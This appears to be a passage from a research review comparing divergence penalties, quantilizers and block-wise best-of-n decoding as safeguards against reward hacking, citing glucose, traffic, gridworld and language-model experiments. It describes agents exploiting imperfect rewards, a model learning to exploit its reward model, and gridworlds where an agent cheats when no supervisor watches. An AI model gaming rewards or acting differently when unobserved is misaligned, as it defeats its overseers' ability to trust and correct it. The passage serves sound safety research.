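The glucose task shows the clearest difference. None of the penalties on actions improved on the base policy at any strength, while the best penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. An agent can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin each time, but the effect on the patient's blood builds up until typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy (the share of time spent in each state) applies directly to those levels.

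The advantage varies. In the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than either penalty on actions. The KL penalty on states had a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, so at least one training run must have gone badly wrong. In the pandemic task, every method did far worse than training on the true reward.

All the penalties also had an advantage in the table, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it earned, which a designer normally can't observe. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −1.15 at its best strength and −54 at a quarter of that strength. In the glucose task, five times the best strength gave a score of −113, well below the base policy's.

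Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action probabilities of the kind they consider can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample includes a good state that the agent can leave permanently for a bad one, where the imperfect reward is higher. Suppose the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, a new policy leaves with probability 2%, and the discount factor is 0.99. The new policy's actions in the good state have a KL divergence of only about 0.004 from the base policy's, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from 50% to 67%. As the leaving probabilities shrink and the horizon lengthens in proportion, the divergence approaches zero while the shift in time spent stays nearly the same.

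A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks leaving first doubles the probability of leaving and otherwise stays, exactly as this new policy does. So in this counterexample, mild per-step quantilization makes the agent's true performance worse than the base policy's, though the time spent in the bad state rises by only a third.

### Why the distinction disappears for a single answer

The language-model column has no separate results for states because the two kinds of penalty are equal in that setting. If a whole response counts as one action, the agent acts once per prompt and its action does not affect which prompt comes next. The divergence between the policies' occupancies then equals the average divergence between their responses.

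For KL divergence, the equality also holds if each token counts as an action. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The probability of reaching a state is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. The equality fails when different sequences can lead to the same state or when chance affects the result. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

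The proof for single tokens doesn't cover the chi-squared divergence, which compounds across tokens instead of adding. Suppose a model draws two independent tokens, each from the top tenth of its original distribution. The divergence is 9 for each token but 10 × 10 − 1 = 99 for the pair, not the 18 that adding would give.

In the language-model experiment, the researchers applied the chi-squared and KL penalties to whole responses. The chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher median reward, and its results varied less between seeds. When another model compared the trained models' responses with the base policy's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. The KL models won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had learned to exploit the reward model. This is some evidence for penalizing large probability ratios more strongly, and a quantilizer's ceiling is an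 extreme form of such a penalty. But the experiment didn't test how to divide the limit among steps.

### When no strength of penalty works

A penalty on occupancy works only if some strength makes the desired policy score higher than both the safe reference policy and the harmful one. Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 10, the desired policy 14 and the harmful one 40. The desired policy's divergence from the safe one is 2, and the harmful policy's is 3. The desired policy beats the safe one only if the penalty is below 2 per unit of divergence, and it beats the harmful one only if the penalty is above 26, so no strength works. If the harmful policy had a divergence of 20, any strength between about 1.44 and 2 would work.

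Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often some penalty strength ranks a desired policy above both a safe and a harmful one in four gridworlds. In each gridworld, they trained the safe policy on a version without the opportunity to cheat, the harmful policy on the observed reward and the desired policy on the true reward. These policies were nearly deterministic, so the researchers added randomness before comparing them, either by weighting actions by their estimated value (softmax) or by making 5% of choices at random. The table gives the share of ten seeds in which such a penalty strength existed.

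| Randomness | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. No strength worked in any seed. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is watching. With softmax policies, every seed had a strength that worked. Even then, there may be no single strength that works for all seeds.

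These results are a weaker test of occupancy penalties than the table might suggest. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies but didn't train any with the penalty, so they didn't check whether such training would find a policy better than all three. They also didn't test a penalty on actions, which might have done even worse. They propose a rival method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it.

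The choice of reference policy also matters. Both studies use tomato-watering gridworlds derived from the same collection, but Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy that was trained on the true reward and takes a random action 10% of the time. This policy is already close to the desired behavior. The 2026 study trained its reference policy on a map without the misleading bucket, so that policy may be farther from the desired one. This difference could explain why the same kind of penalty succeeds in Laidlaw and colleagues' study and usually fails in the 2026 study.

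A hard limit, like a quantilizer's, would do better on this ranking test. In the numerical example, a limit of 2.5 on the divergence excludes the harmful policy however much that policy earns. But an agent that can randomize over complete policies could follow the harmful policy in two thirds of its runs and the safe one in the rest. This would keep its divergence at or below 2 and earn it 30, more than twice as much as the desired policy. A hard limit reduces how often the agent does harm, but it doesn't make the agent prefer the desired policy.

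### Best-of-n over blocks of different lengths

Work on text generation comes closest to varying the size of a step. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* samples several continuations, or blocks, of a fixed number of tokens from a small language model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response is finished. A separate scorer predicts the reward the finished response would get if the original model wrote the rest. If one block covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n.

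In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the response. Choosing the best of six continuations for each block gave about the same length and divergence as choosing the best of 50 whole responses. The divergence figures are upper bounds, calculated by adding log n − (n − 1)/n for each block, where n is the number of candidates. This formula gives 2.9 for best-of-50 and 0.96 for each best-of-6 block, so the similar divergences imply about three blocks per response. The cost bound is then 6³ = 216 for choosing block by block, but only 50 for choosing whole responses, even though their divergence figures are about equal.

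The difference grows quickly with length. Ten best-of-6 blocks have a divergence of at most 9.6, within the researchers' range of below 10, but their cost bound is 6^10, or about 60 million. Best-of-n over whole responses reaches the same divergence at n of about 39,500, where its cost bound is also about 39,500. Divergence is therefore a poor guide to protection against a rare harm.

Selecting in blocks did less well on other tasks. It clearly improved helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger model, but for a given divergence it didn't match best-of-n over whole responses. The same was true of summaries. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence, and reweighting token by token did little to improve helpfulness. The researchers didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because these would no longer reduce computation.

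Poor forecasts could explain part of this. A reward model for whole responses agreed with about 71% of people's preferences on new examples, while the two scorers for partial text agreed with 63%, even when scoring complete responses. Blocks did best on length, which is probably easier to predict than helpfulness. Even for length, only the less noisy of the two scorers matched best-of-n.

*CoDe* (2025) is more optimistic about block-by-block selection, which it applies to models that generate images by removing noise in many steps. It argues that this method is also optimal because it lies between two methods that are each almost optimal. But a method in between can be worse than both, and the results for small blocks suggest that block-by-block selection sometimes is.

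The model with 100 independent trades illustrates how large the gap can be when forecasts are perfect. Taking the better of two candidates for every trade gains 56, with a divergence of 19.3. Best-of-n over whole plans reaches the same divergence at n of about 660 million and gains only slightly more, about 60. The cost bound is about 660 million for the whole-plan method and 2^100, or about 10^30, for choosing trade by trade.

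In a later experiment on 1,024 prompts, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* compares selection in blocks of 16 tokens with selection among whole responses of 256 tokens, using the lowest of several rewards as the measure of success. Selection among four candidates per block gave a higher reward than best-of-16 over whole responses and generated a quarter as much text. However, its limits were much looser. For a full-length response of 16 blocks, the upper bound on divergence is 10.2 for selection in blocks and 1.8 for best-of-16. The cost bound is 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, for selection in blocks and 16 for best-of-16. Best-of-n over whole responses would need about 72,000 candidates to reach the same divergence bound as selection in blocks, so the comparison measures savings in computation rather than reward under equal limits.
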